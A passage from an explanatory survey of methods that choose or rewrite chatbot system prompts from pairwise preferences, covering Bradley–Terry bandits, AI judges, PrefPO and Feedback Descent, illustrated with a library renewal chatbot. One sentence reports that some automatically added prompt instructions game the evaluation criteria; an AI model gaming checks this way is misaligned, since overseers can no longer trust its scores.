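The Bradley–Terry model can't represent a cycle, so its highest-utility prompt is always a Condorcet winner. Assuming this model lets a method learn from fewer comparisons. The model would rank the prompts by total wins and put B first if it were fitted to the table above with the same number of comparisons for every pair.

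### Learning from similar prompts

Lin and colleagues built APOHF (automated prompt optimization with human feedback) on the Bradley–Terry model. It is meant for lists of prompts far too long to test pair by pair. In their main experiment, ChatGPT wrote 200 candidate prompts for each task, and the search used 150 comparisons, which covered fewer than 1% of the 19,900 possible pairs. To work with so few comparisons, the method assumes that similar prompts perform about equally well.

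1. A pre-trained language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. A small neural network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, reads the embedding and predicts the prompt's utility, h. Before each comparison it trains from scratch on all the choices so far. The loss is the one used for reward models, plus a penalty on large weights.
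3. The first prompt in the next pair is the one with the highest predicted utility.
4. The second is the one with the highest upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted utility.
5. The user sees one response from each prompt and picks the better one.

The bound in the fourth step is

h(x) + ν √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

Here g is the difference between the gradients for prompt x and the first prompt. A gradient measures how much a prompt's predicted utility would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. V is a small constant plus the sum of the products ggᵀ from earlier pairs, so the bonus is large when x differs from the first prompt in ways that weren't covered by earlier pairs. With a single weight, a starting constant of 0.1 and a g of 1 every time, the square root would fall from 3.16 before any comparisons to 0.31 after ten. The parameter ν sets how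 much the method explores.

Suppose prompt B has the highest predicted utility, 0.5, and is chosen as the first prompt in the pair. C has a prediction of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while D has a prediction of -0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.8. With ν set to 1, C's bound is 0.4 and D's is 0.7, so B is compared with D. The comparison reduces the uncertainty about D, and if D loses, the next comparison will probably include C.

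After the last comparison, APOHF trains its network once more and reports the prompt with the highest predicted utility among those it has shown. The network's prediction for a prompt also uses the results of similar prompts. Choosing by win rate wouldn't work, because a prompt that won its only comparison would have a perfect record.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 30 simple tasks. On average, it found more accurate prompts than random search, a linear version of the same idea, or double Thompson sampling, another bandit method. In a related experiment on choosing responses, replacing its pairs with random ones made the results much worse. Setting ν to zero also hurt performance, while raising it to 10 made little difference, since the first prompt in each pair was still the network's best guess. The table shows five of the nine tasks for which Lin and colleagues print the prompts.

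| Task | At the start | After 10 comparisons | After 60 | After 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the opposite of a word | 45% | 70% | – | – |
| Sort words alphabetically | 40% | – | 85% | – |
| Pick the animals out of a list | 0% | – | 95% | – |
| Name the larger of two animals | 30% | – | 55% | 100% |
| Say if a text is positive or negative | 0% | – | 0% | 90% |

Accuracy rises in jumps because many candidates describe the wrong task. After 60 comparisons, the best prompt for the last task was still "provide an output based on the given input". The library should expect smaller gains because its four prompts all describe the right task. It should also read the winning prompt before using it, because the prompt that scored 100% on larger animals ended with a stray list of five animals, apparently left over from the examples ChatGPT had seen.

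### Simulated users who rarely make mistakes

A program simulated the choices, and no person judged any of these responses. The program measured each prompt's accuracy on 20 validation questions, treated that accuracy as the prompt's utility, and drew each choice using the probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula.

Lin and colleagues rescaled the prompts' scores to have a standard deviation of 10, to keep the feedback from being too noisy. With raw accuracy as the utility, a prompt with 70% accuracy would have beaten one with 45% only 56% of the time, and a prompt with 100% accuracy would have beaten one with 0% only 73% of the time. After rescaling, a prompt one standard deviation better than another wins more than 99.99% of the time. If the scores follow a bell curve, the worse of two randomly chosen prompts wins about 4% of the time. By comparison, the flip rate implied by people's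 repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was 20%.

There is a larger difference between these simulated users and real ones. The simulated choice depends on a prompt's accuracy over 20 questions, whereas a person sees one response from each prompt to a single question. Take two prompts with accuracies of 70% and 75%, and suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the list. The rescaled gap is then 2.5, and the simulated user picks the better prompt 92% of the time. Now imagine a person who always recognises a correct answer and tosses a coin when both answers are right or both are wrong. That person picks the better prompt with probability

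1/2 + (0.75 - 0.70)/2 = 52.5%

By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a 92% win rate takes 11 comparisons and detecting a 52.5% win rate takes 3,136. Even the improvement from 45% to 70% on opposites would give a win rate of only 62.5%. Confirming that rate for a single pair of prompts would take about 125 comparisons, but APOHF found the better prompt among 200 candidates after 10 comparisons.

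The comparison counts in the table are therefore a best case. When Lin and colleagues increased the noise, APOHF's lead shrank until all the methods performed about the same.

If the library's prompts are combinations of a few parts, results for one prompt can inform estimates for others that share its parts, without embeddings. Two tones, two lengths and a link or no link make eight prompts, but a Bradley–Terry model that gives each part its own utility has to estimate only three differences, one each for tone, length and link. Saeed, Saba and Candelieri tried this approach in *Cost-Aware Preference-Based Bayesian Optimization for Structured Prompt Configuration of Large Language Models*, on a menu of 23,328 combinations of prompt parts and settings. They converted accuracy scores into choices. In all six pairings of two small real language models with three tasks, a model fitted directly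 to the scores ranked untested combinations better than one fitted to the choices. So when a program can score the answers, turning the scores into comparisons may only lose information.

### Double Thompson sampling, one round at a time

The Prompt Duel Optimizer of Wu and colleagues uses an AI judge to make the comparisons. It counts the wins in each pair separately, so it can handle cyclic preferences. It chooses the next pair by double Thompson sampling, which draws random guesses at the unknown win rates and acts as if they were true, without using embeddings or the Bradley–Terry model.

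Suppose the library runs this method in batches of 25 comparisons and has recorded these wins after seven batches. Each row shows how many times one prompt beat each of the others. Two of the batches compared B with C.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| B | 15 | – | 23 | 21 |
| C | 11 | 27 | – | 14 |
| D | 13 | 4 | 11 | – |

Every observed win rate gets a margin of √(α log t / N), where N is the number of comparisons for that pair, t is the current round, and α is a constant that Wu and colleagues set to 1.2. In round 8, the margin is 31.6 percentage points for a pair with 25 comparisons and 22.3 for a pair with 50.

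The first step is to count how many rivals each prompt might still beat. A prompt might still beat a rival if its win rate against that rival plus the margin is at least 50%. A, B and C might each still beat all three rivals. D has won 16% of its comparisons with B, and adding the margin gives only 47.6%, so D can't be the first prompt in this round.

For each of the other three, the computer draws a plausible win rate against every rival from a beta distribution with parameters W + 1 and L + 1, where W and L are the numbers of wins and losses. This distribution centres near the observed win rate and narrows as comparisons accumulate. The draws might be as follows.

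| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Draws above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 43% | 51% | 45% | 1 |
| B | 62% | – | 52% | 79% | 3 |
| C | 47% | 48% | – | 58% | 1 |

B has the most draws above 50%, so it becomes the first prompt. This took some luck, because B has so far lost narrowly to C, and its draw against C would exceed 50% only about 29% of the time. Drawing at random means that any prompt that might be the best can still be chosen.

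The method then chooses an opponent for B. It first removes any rival that B has clearly beaten, meaning that B's win rate against it minus the margin is above 50%. For D, this is 84% minus 31.6 points, or 52.4%, so D is removed again. The computer draws new win rates against B for the other two, say 38% for A and 56% for C. C's is higher, so the next 25 comparisons are between B and C. If B wins 14 of them, it will have 37 wins to C's 38.

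D can still return, because the margin grows slowly with the round number. If B and D aren't compared again, D's upper limit against B will pass 50% in round 12, which would be the library's last round with a budget of 300 comparisons.

### How well the duels worked

Wu and colleagues tested the Prompt Duel Optimizer on 16 multiple-choice tasks from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Each run began with 20 prompts and had 30 rounds of 25 comparisons, and the method generated new prompts twice during the run. Llama-3.3-70B answered the questions and judged the answers. The optimizer had the highest average accuracy on 13 of the 16 tasks. The alternatives were no prompt, two standard instructions to reason in steps, and another search method that compares two prompts and keeps the winner.

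The largest leads were substantial. Accuracy was 64.1% on a task that involves tracking seven objects, against 54.3% for the next best method, and 94.2% against 86.1% on a puzzle about who is lying. Other leads were tiny, such as 93.7% against 93.4% on questions about a table of penguins. Another method could easily win some of the 13 tasks if the researchers repeated the runs.

In a separate test of how much the choice of pairs matters, Wu and colleagues started from 50 prompts for answering search queries and compared several ways of pairing them. They scored the leading prompt's answers from 1 to 5. On queries that asked for a description, double Thompson sampling reached 4.52 after five rounds, while random pairing reached 4.48 after 15. Double Thompson sampling also roughly matched random pairing with a third of the comparisons on numeric and location queries, but not on queries about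 entities. Wu and colleagues suggest that Thompson sampling's random draws suit short, noisy searches because rules based only on confidence limits use too many comparisons to separate prompts that are almost equally good.

They didn't test APOHF. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, APOHF beat a version of double Thompson sampling that used ten neural networks, but the simulated choices had almost no noise and the list of prompts was long. For four prompts and judges as noisy as patrons, a table of wins is simpler and probably good enough.

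### When the judge can't tell which answer is right

The Prompt Duel Optimizer did worst relative to its rivals on a geometry task, where it reached 59.8% accuracy and the search that keeps the winner of each pair reached 65.0%. The candidates included better prompts, because accuracy rose to 71.2% when Wu and colleagues used the correct answers to select from the same set.

The judge was the weak point. Wu and colleagues counted how often it chose the correct answer when two prompts gave different answers to a question. Random guessing would be right half the time.

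| Judge | Geometry | Tracking seven objects | Who is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87% | 98% | 99% |

With a perfect judge, a search over 20 geometry prompts found the best one by the fourth round. With Llama as the judge, the search's top choice stayed between sixth and eighth best. On the object-tracking task, where Llama was a good judge, the top choice rose to second best. Replacing Llama with Claude fixed the geometry search, and the resulting prompts outperformed the rival method at every budget tested.

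Random mistakes tend to average out, so the lack of progress on geometry suggests that some of Llama's errors consistently favoured the same prompts. One possible cause is that when two answers matched, the judge compared their reasoning, and on geometry it often preferred the reasoning of the less accurate prompt. Wu and colleagues found that counting verdicts based on reasoning as less than a full win often made the search steadier.

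They also checked Llama's scores on search queries against human opinion. Ten graduate students compared 20 pairs of answers to which Llama had given different scores, and on average 87% of them preferred the answer with the higher score. The check is small and doesn't cover geometry.

### A different prompt for each user

All these methods look for one prompt that suits everyone. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies how to choose a prompt for each new user from a fixed set. Its six prompts make a chatbot tutor behave in different ways, for example as a rigorous prover, a guide who asks questions, or a patient step-by-step coach. In each test, the search began with no data, and 350 students arrived one after another, each asking 24 questions. For every question, the student saw answers from two of the tutors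 and chose one.

GPT-6 Luna simulated each student from a written profile of background and tastes. In the final tests, the researchers used students and topics they had not used to design the method.

Students have to read both answers, so the regret is the sum of how far each one falls short of the best available. If the best tutor's answer has a utility of 1.0 and the student sees answers worth 0.9 and 0.6, the regret is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Some of this is unavoidable, because even a system with perfect knowledge of the student would have to show a second tutor's answer. If the second-best answer is worth 0.9, the unavoidable regret is 0.1 and the excess regret is 0.4.

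The CODuel method describes a student with seven numbers. Six record how much the student likes each tutor, and one records how closely the student's choices follow another model's assessment of which style suits the question. CODuel learns from finished sessions how these numbers vary across students. It uses that pattern as its starting estimate for the next student, then updates the estimate after every choice. It sometimes shows a slightly worse pair if the student's choice would help it pick better ones later. CODuel doesn't use the pattern from earlier students if it predicts choices no better than learning about each student alone.

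The table shows how much of the excess regret from random pairs each approach removed.

| How the two tutors were chosen | New profiles | Profiles built from traits | Traits plus personal quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pair for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Learning about each student alone | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Best of the existing methods | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Each student's best pair, known in advance | 76% | 66% | 68% |

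The gap between the first and last rows is the most useful result for the library. It means most of the possible improvement came from knowing the student, and little from finding a pair of tutors that suited everyone. The study probably exaggerates this, because it used profiles written to have distinct tastes and chose the common pair using a different group of students. CODuel also got 24 choices from each student, while a patron who asks one question about a renewal gives it almost nothing to adapt to. It could still use what it had learned from other patrons.

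Two of the authors checked the simulation by judging which answer the described student would prefer in 204 comparisons. GPT-6 Luna agreed with one of them 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%, while the two authors agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, and the authors, like the model, were guessing someone else's taste. GPT-6 Luna's choices also supplied the utilities used for scoring, but CODuel still came first when Puech and colleagues repeated the test with a different judge. They haven't measured whether real students would be happier or learn more, and they note that the style students prefer may not be the one that teaches them best.

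### Searches with real people

The three published searches with real people described here come close to the library's task, but none had users compare text responses to choose from a fixed list of system prompts.

In *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026), 16 people created pictures without seeing the prompts. In each round, they saw nine images and selected the ones closest to what they wanted. The software kept the prompts behind the selected images and wrote new ones for the next round. Participants reached a satisfying image in fewer rounds and less time than with an existing prompt-editing tool, and reported less mental effort. Selecting one of nine images gives eight comparisons at a glance, but people can't compare nine written answers that quickly. Li and colleagues suggest showing fewer candidates at a time when people have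 to read text. Each search was also for one person and one picture, so it didn't require combining different people's tastes.

A much larger experiment used text, but selected responses instead of prompts. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), 960 Mechanical Turk workers made a series of pairwise choices, which the system used to find a response they would like. A session took about 7.5 minutes and paid $1.80. The improvements with simulated users carried over to people. This is encouraging for the other simulated results, but it doesn't show that the same number of comparisons would find a prompt that works well on future questions.

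The closest case to the library's in practice is *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), which improved the system prompt of Ash, a mental health chatbot with real users. It measured how many users came back the next day and used no pairwise feedback. Each of its eight cycles ran an A/B test for about 48 hours, giving different users either the current prompt or one of one to three new candidates that clinicians had reviewed. The team rejected any candidate that did worse on checks for safety or sycophancy, then adopted the best of the rest if it beat the current prompt.

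Seven of the eight cycles produced a new prompt, but only two of the improvements were statistically convincing on their own. The measured gains compounded to 29.4%, which Zhu and colleagues reduced to 13.2% after correcting for the tendency to pick prompts that scored well by chance. The team measured whether people returned to the chatbot, partly because this needs no survey, but people may return for reasons other than being helped.

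The library could also run an A/B test, counting how many patrons complete their renewal under each prompt. This measures whether patrons succeed rather than which response they prefer, and each patron reads only one response. However, each patron provides less information about the difference between the prompts. Detecting a rise in completed renewals from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 patrons per prompt, at the usual 80% power. Every renewal request would provide data, though, while only one request in twenty currently produces a comparison. If all 200 daily requests were about renewals, a test of two prompts would take 15 days, half the time the library needs to collect 300 comparisons.

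## Writing new prompts from comparisons

Even a perfect search can only find the best of the library's four prompts, and a better one may not be on the list. Perhaps patrons would most like an answer that begins with how long a renewal lasts and then gives the steps. None of the four prompts includes that instruction, and no number of comparisons among them would suggest it, so a person or a model has to write a fifth prompt.

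Choices alone give little help in writing new prompts. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, point out that a choice between two responses conveys at most one bit. It usually conveys much less. If the better prompt wins 60% of the time, and the library has no idea beforehand which one is better, a single choice provides about 0.03 bits about which is better and no information about what either prompt lacks. The Prompt Duel Optimizer adds new prompts during its search, but it writes them without any explanation of why earlier ones lost.

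### What a reason adds

Suppose a patron picks the short answer over the step-by-step one and adds, "I was already logged in." Based on the choice alone, we might edit the prompt to ask for shorter answers, but the patron's reason suggests asking for steps that start after the login page instead.

Someone who sees only which response an annotator preferred can badly misjudge the reason. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. A user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other is longer, names the two words it can't interpret and asks for context. The annotator preferred the longer one, and wrote that the first came across as snarky and dismissive. A prompt writer who saw only the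 choice might have assumed the annotator wanted more detail and asked for longer answers.

Asking people for their reasons adds little time to a comparison, but their explanations aren't fully reliable, as Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed. It is therefore best to treat a reason as a proposed edit to the prompt and test that edit with further comparisons.

### Rewriting the prompt that lost

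Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, describe a simple way to turn reasons into prompts. AI models do all the judging and rewriting.

1. The search starts with a pool of at least two prompts. If the user supplies only one, a model writes a variant of it.
2. The software draws two prompts at random and collects the task model's outputs under each.
3. An AI judge reads both sets of outputs and a short description of what counts as good. It picks the better set and explains what was wrong with the other.
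4. A model rewrites the losing prompt to fix those faults.
5. The new prompt joins the pool, and the process returns to the second step.

The judge never sees the prompts, so it can't reward a prompt for good instructions if the outputs don't follow them. The rewriting model has more information because it also receives the whole exchange with the judge.

The method rewrites the loser, even though the winner is closer to what the user wants, because the explanation mostly lists the loser's faults and a repaired loser can overtake the winner. Singhal and colleagues also suspect that this keeps prompts tidy, because edits don't pile up on a single prompt as quickly. When they drew the two prompts with the highest Elo ratings instead of a random pair, it made no real difference. Each rating rested on very few verdicts, probably too few to rank the prompts.

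On the question-answering tasks, PrefPO's judge read each prompt's answers to as many as 50 questions before giving a single verdict. This would not carry over to patrons, who read one answer from each prompt.

### With and without the correct answers

The main test covered nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-4o answered the questions, and GPT-5 judged the outputs and rewrote the prompts, making 15 rewrites per run. In one version the judge was given the correct answers, and in the other it had to decide which outputs were right without them. The comparison included three established methods in which a language model also writes or revises prompts. The table shows average accuracy and the results on two of the tasks, working out whom a pronoun refers to and deciding whether an argument is valid.

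| Method | Nine tasks | Pronouns | Valid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 71.3% | 54.8% | 87.2% |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 82.9% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| TextGrad | 85.0% | 78.0% | 89.6% |
| GEPA | 87.0% | 69.8% | 91.2% |
| MIPROv2 | 87.3% | 77.6% | 86.2% |
| PrefPO, judge sees correct answers | 87.5% | 81.8% | 91.9% |
| PrefPO, judge doesn't see them | 83.9% | 67.7% | 92.9% |

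With the correct answers, PrefPO did about as well as the best of the other methods. Without them, it lost 8 to 14 percentage points on three tasks and changed little on the other six. Its average was then only one point higher than with a prompt containing three worked examples, which takes a few minutes to write. Even this version probably relied on some correct answers, because the team appears to have chosen the final prompts using validation questions with known answers.

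On the pronoun task, when the judge was given 50 questions with their answers, it picked the better prompt 90% of the time (counting ties as correct), and 89% of the rewrites improved on the prompt they replaced. Without the answers, the judge was right 45% of the time, only 40% of the rewrites were improvements, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 5 points. PrefPO doesn't test a rewrite before adding it to the pool, so a poor judge fills the pool with worse prompts.

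An AI judge can do well without labels if it can check the criteria by reading the output. Singhal and colleagues also built a set of 148 requests with instructions such as a word limit or a banned letter. GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 attempts. On this set, the judge picked the better prompt 82% of the time without labels. After optimization, 82.4% of PrefPO's prompts passed all 20 new attempts, against 84.5% of TextGrad's, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the gain came in the first five rewrites. A library could similarly trust an AI judge to check that answers stay under 100 words, but not to determine whether patrons want answers that short.

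### Prompts that grow

Automatic rewriting tends to make prompts longer. On the 148 requests, TextGrad's prompts averaged 14.7 times the length of the originals and PrefPO's 4.7 times. The share of repeated three-word sequences rose by 11.7 percentage points with TextGrad and by 4.4 with PrefPO. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, MIPROv2's prompts had the most repetition, at 34% of the text, compared with 1.4% for PrefPO's.

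One task was to write a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop and end it with a fixed sentence. TextGrad produced a 4,002-character prompt that banned curly quotation marks and tabs and told the model to check the character code of the final question mark. PrefPO's 350-character prompt worked just as reliably. A separate problem is that some added instructions game the criteria.

Length matters more for a system prompt than for a single request, because the operator pays to process it with every request and a librarian must be able to read and correct it. Telling the rewriting model to make minimal changes cut the growth in length to 2.2 times, but the share of prompts that passed all 20 attempts fell to 75.7%.

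Sixteen people rated a sample of these prompts for readability and ease of maintenance, without knowing which method had produced them. On average, they gave PrefPO's prompts 3.5 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.6. The raters all worked at Distyl AI, the company that developed PrefPO, and they agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance.

### One champion and a file of critiques

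Feedback Descent keeps a single best prompt, the champion. A language model reads it together with all the critiques so far and writes a challenger. An evaluator compares the two, picks one and writes a critique explaining why. The challenger replaces the champion only if it wins, but the method keeps the critique even if the challenger lost, so the model can use it when writing the next one.

This addresses two weaknesses of PrefPO, which passes on only the latest critique and adds every rewrite to the pool. However, an unreliable comparison can still promote a worse prompt. If a challenger would win 40% of patrons' choices against the champion, a single choice will promote it 40% of the time. Requiring a majority of 25 choices reduces this to about 15%.

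Lee and colleagues tested the method on prompts for four tasks, using two models to answer the questions. GEPA was the strongest of the other prompt optimizers.

| Task | GEPA, Qwen3-8B | Feedback Descent, Qwen3-8B | GEPA, GPT-4.1 mini | Feedback Descent, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts | 62.3 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| Following instructions | 38.6 | 38.8 | 52.7 | 54.6 |
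| Checking claims against sources | 52.3 | 60.0 | 51.7 | 57.7 |
| Protecting private details | 91.9 | 90.9 | 94.5 | 85.7 |

The two methods perform about equally overall, but Feedback Descent is clearly better at checking claims and GEPA at privacy with GPT-4.1 mini.

The comparisons in these prompt experiments came from task accuracy, not from the preferences of a person or AI judge. The software ran both prompts on training questions and grouped the questions by which prompts had succeeded. A language model then proposed what the questions in each group had in common, and a statistical test discarded the proposals that the results didn't support. The remaining proposals became the critique, for example that the challenger tends to fail when a question contains two conditions. This method is much more systematic than a patron's remark, but it requires a score for every answer.

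### Why reasons might speed up a search

Lee and colleagues compare a critique to a gradient, the direction in which a function rises fastest. Someone looking for a hilltop in fog gets there sooner by feeling the slope than by comparing the heights of two random spots.

Their proof replaces text with a point z that has d adjustable features, and assumes that quality is a smooth function of z. Each critique supplies a direction that is, on average, α times the true gradient, plus noise whose size relative to the gradient is at most σ. With a suitable step size, the expected distance from the best possible quality shrinks at each step:

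new gap ≤ (1 - μα² / (L(α² + σ²))) × old gap

The constant L limits how quickly the slope can change. μ guarantees a noticeable slope wherever quality is far from its maximum, so the search can't get stuck on a poor plateau. If α and σ are both 1 and L is ten times μ, the factor is 0.95 and the gap halves within 14 steps. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula.

Random sampling does far worse. If the search draws N points and keeps the best, the gap shrinks roughly as N^(-2/d), where d is the number of features. Halving the gap takes 2^(d/2) times as many points, or 32 times as many with 10 features and about 1,000 times as many with 20.

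The contrast exaggerates the value of a critique. It assumes that each critique covers every feature, whereas "I was already logged in" concerns only one. Lee and colleagues also show that if each critique reveals the slope along a single feature, the number of critiques needed grows in proportion to d. Their exponential bounds apply only to random sampling and trying every point on a grid. A search that makes small changes and keeps the winners can do much better than either, even without critiques. The proof also assumes a smooth space, which prompts do not form, and Lee and colleagues offer it as motivation rather than a guarantee.

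They directly compared reasons with bare choices in a search for molecules that bind to six proteins and resemble usable drugs. Chemistry software supplied detailed feedback on each attempt. The average score was 9.91 with the full feedback, 8.17 when the model learned only whether the newest molecule was better, and 8.13 with no feedback. Attaching the explanations to the wrong molecules gave 7.81, so their content mattered. When half the explanations were shuffled, scores on the three proteins tested fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points, which suggests that people's imperfect reasons could still help. But a patron's remark contains much less information than a chemistry report, and it is unknown how much such remarks would improve prompts.

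### Turning old comparisons into principles

Most existing datasets contain choices without reasons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose reasons for the choices. It reverses Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that judges responses using a written list of principles (a constitution), by trying to infer such a list from existing judgements.

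1. A language model reads one comparison at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The software groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, drawn at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison and records which response it favours, if it applies at all.
5. The software discards principles that rarely apply or don't predict the choices, and ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions.

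If patrons chose step-by-step answers in most of the library's 100 comparisons, the list might include "select the response that gives the steps in order". This principle can go directly into a system prompt once it is rewritten as "give the steps in order".

Findeis and colleagues checked whether an AI judge given the list could reproduce choices it hadn't seen. On ordinary human choices, GPT-4o did about as well without the list, because it had already learned similar preferences in training. So they reversed the choices in the dataset and ran the method again. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with a list based on 65 comparisons. The lists evidently contained information the model didn't already have.

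The method also finds preferences that a developer may not want to copy. Where a principle favouring numbered lists applied, it matched people's choices 73% of the time in one dataset and 62% in another. The library would have to decide whether its patrons find numbered steps useful or only like how they look. It can't tell from the principles, because they only correlate with the choices, and quite different sets of principles may fit the same data equally well.

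Later work has found further weaknesses. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) notes that the method depends on a model finding a general principle in a single pair, and experiments with grouping the pairs first. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three datasets with six models. An AI judge using the lists reproduced 64.5% of unseen choices. That is well below 80%, the most that even perfect knowledge of people's preferences could predict if they flipped a fifth of their choices at random.

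A list also doesn't settle what to do when its principles conflict. Clifford and colleagues applied the same lists in two ways, by giving an AI judge the whole list and by taking a majority vote of the principles, and the verdicts matched only 73% of the time. Showing the model examples where a principle had failed and asking it to rewrite the principle raised this agreement to 78%. Different models applying the same principle chose the same response about 73% of the time, while one model repeated its own choice 81% of the time. A library that changes its model should therefore test its prompt again, even if the wording stays the same.

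### From principles to a working prompt

*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) tests whether comparisons can be used to produce better responses, rather than only to predict choices. The method turns about 20 comparisons into principles, and the principles into a system prompt. On specialised datasets, AI judges often preferred the resulting responses to those of DPO-trained models. But on Anthropic's general helpfulness data, which comes from people's choices about all kinds of requests, the prompt scored 0.55, barely above the 0.50 expected by chance. Twenty comparisons about everything from recipes to tax probably don't share a short list of principles, though the library's requests are much more alike.

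How the principles were worded mattered at least as much as the number of comparisons. Using 50 comparisons instead of 20 brought no reliable gain. With the same randomly chosen comparisons, principles written as a flowing description of how to behave beat the DPO-trained models 70% of the time, while a numbered list of the same principles beat them 47%. A Gemma model both proposed the principles and judged the responses, so its preferences may explain some of that difference.

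Written reasons can improve the principles as well. Bell and colleagues took five of a constitution's ten principles from annotators' explanations and five from people's general statements about how AI should behave. When 51 people compared it with a constitution from the original inverse method, 41 personally preferred the new one. The general statements may account for much of this preference, since many participants mentioned safety or fairness, which rarely come up in annotators' explanations. A separate group who rated the principles one by one showed no clear preference for either set.

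### Who did the judging

| Work | Source of the comparisons | Test of the result |
|---|---|---|
| PrefPO | AI judge | Answer keys and automatic checks |
| Feedback Descent, on prompts | Task accuracy | Task accuracy |
| Findeis and colleagues | Mostly people | AI judge's match with the recorded choices |
| Clifford and colleagues | People | Match with people's choices |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Existing datasets, only some of them from people | AI judges |
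| Bell and colleagues | People, with written reasons | People reading the principles |

None of these results comes from people comparing a chatbot's responses before and after its prompt was rewritten. The closest evidence is the image experiment by Li and colleagues, in which software wrote new prompts based on the pictures people selected.

### One cycle at the library

Suppose the library uses prompt B and invites patrons to explain their choices. A patron asks how to renew a book that is due tomorrow. B's response has seven numbered steps, starting at the login page. A's response is one sentence about pressing "Renew" on the loans page. The patron picks A's response and writes, "I was already logged in, and I wanted to know how much longer I'd have."

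A language model receives prompt B and this comment. Its first draft tells the assistant to begin with the exact new return date. The librarian notices that the assistant can't see patrons' accounts, so this instruction could lead it to make up dates. The corrected version, prompt E, tells the assistant to begin with the length of a renewal, then give numbered steps from the loans page, and put login help in the last line.

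One patron's comment may not represent the others, and people who can't log in might like E less. The library therefore compares E with B on the next 25 requests where patrons make a choice, which takes two and a half days. If patrons would choose E 60% of the time, it has about an 85% chance of winning this round. If E loses, the library keeps B and adds the new comments to the file for the next attempt.

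With 300 comparisons, the library could run six such rounds and save 150 for a final test of the surviving prompt against B on new requests. That test would have an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of about 61%. It is worth running because a prompt may win a short round by luck. Patrons' comments from each round can also guide the next rewrite. Even if only one patron in five comments, each round brings about five comments, and the librarian can give priority to complaints that more than one patron makes.

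## What training and prompt search share, and where they differ

The library could use the same 300 choices and nearly the same formula for preference-based training and prompt search. The methods differ in the last step, when training produces new weights and prompt search produces a prompt.

### One likelihood, two kinds of utility

Write x for a request, y for a response and s for a system prompt. Training gives each response a utility r(x, y), while prompt search gives each prompt a utility h(s). The losses for one recorded choice are

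training: -log σ(r(x, chosen response) - r(x, rejected response))

prompt search: -log σ(h(prompt behind the chosen response) - h(prompt behind the rejected one))

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives a general form that covers both training and prompt search. A neural network scores an option in a context, and the same loss fits it to people's choices in both cases. The network is a reward model when the contexts are requests and the options are responses, and it does the job of the network in APOHF when the options are prompts and there is no context. The paper proves a bound on the error in the estimated score difference between any two options, and the bound tightens as comparisons of similar pairs accumulate. The proof needs extremely wide networks and the experiments used synthetic data, so the paper supports the general approach more than any particular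 reward model.

The utility of a prompt hides an average. If r(x, y) describes patrons' choices between responses, the win rate of prompt s against prompt s' is

W(s, s') = average of σ(r(x, y) - r(x, y'))

The average is over requests x, responses y that the model writes under s, and responses y' that it writes under s'. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu and colleagues use the same average to compare two trained models.

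Suppose that 30% of the library's requests come from new patrons, who need the steps, and 70% from regulars, who mostly find them tedious.

| | New patrons | Regulars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of B's response minus A's | +4 | -1 | +0.5 |
| Win rate of B over A | 98% | 27% | 48% |

B's responses have the higher average utility, but B loses slightly more often than it wins. The curve σ flattens at the top, so a difference of 4 adds little more to the win rate than a difference of 3 would. Prompt search scores the two prompts as nearly tied, with h(B) about 0.07 below h(A). The goal of training is the highest average utility, and B is clearly ahead on that measure. Liu and colleagues treat the two measures as equivalent, which is correct if a model can give every request its best response, because that response wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. The measures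 can disagree when one of two prompts must be chosen for everyone.

A reward model can learn both halves of the table, as long as the text of the request shows whether the patron is new. Training would then push the model towards giving steps to new patrons and a single sentence to regulars. The prompt utilities don't capture that pattern. To use it, the library would have to add a prompt such as "give the steps only to people who seem new", or fit a utility h(x, s) that depends on the request and use it to choose a prompt for each request.

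The averaging also adds noise. A win or loss with probability p has a variance of p(1 - p), which is 0.250 for a comparison between A and B. If the library knew which kind of patron was asking, the variance would fall to 0.143 on average, so the other 0.107, or 43% of the total, comes from variation in which kind of patron asks. Unlike a single number per prompt, a reward model that takes the request as input can account for this part. Showing the same two responses to more patrons wouldn't reduce it, which is another reason to spread a prompt test across many requests.

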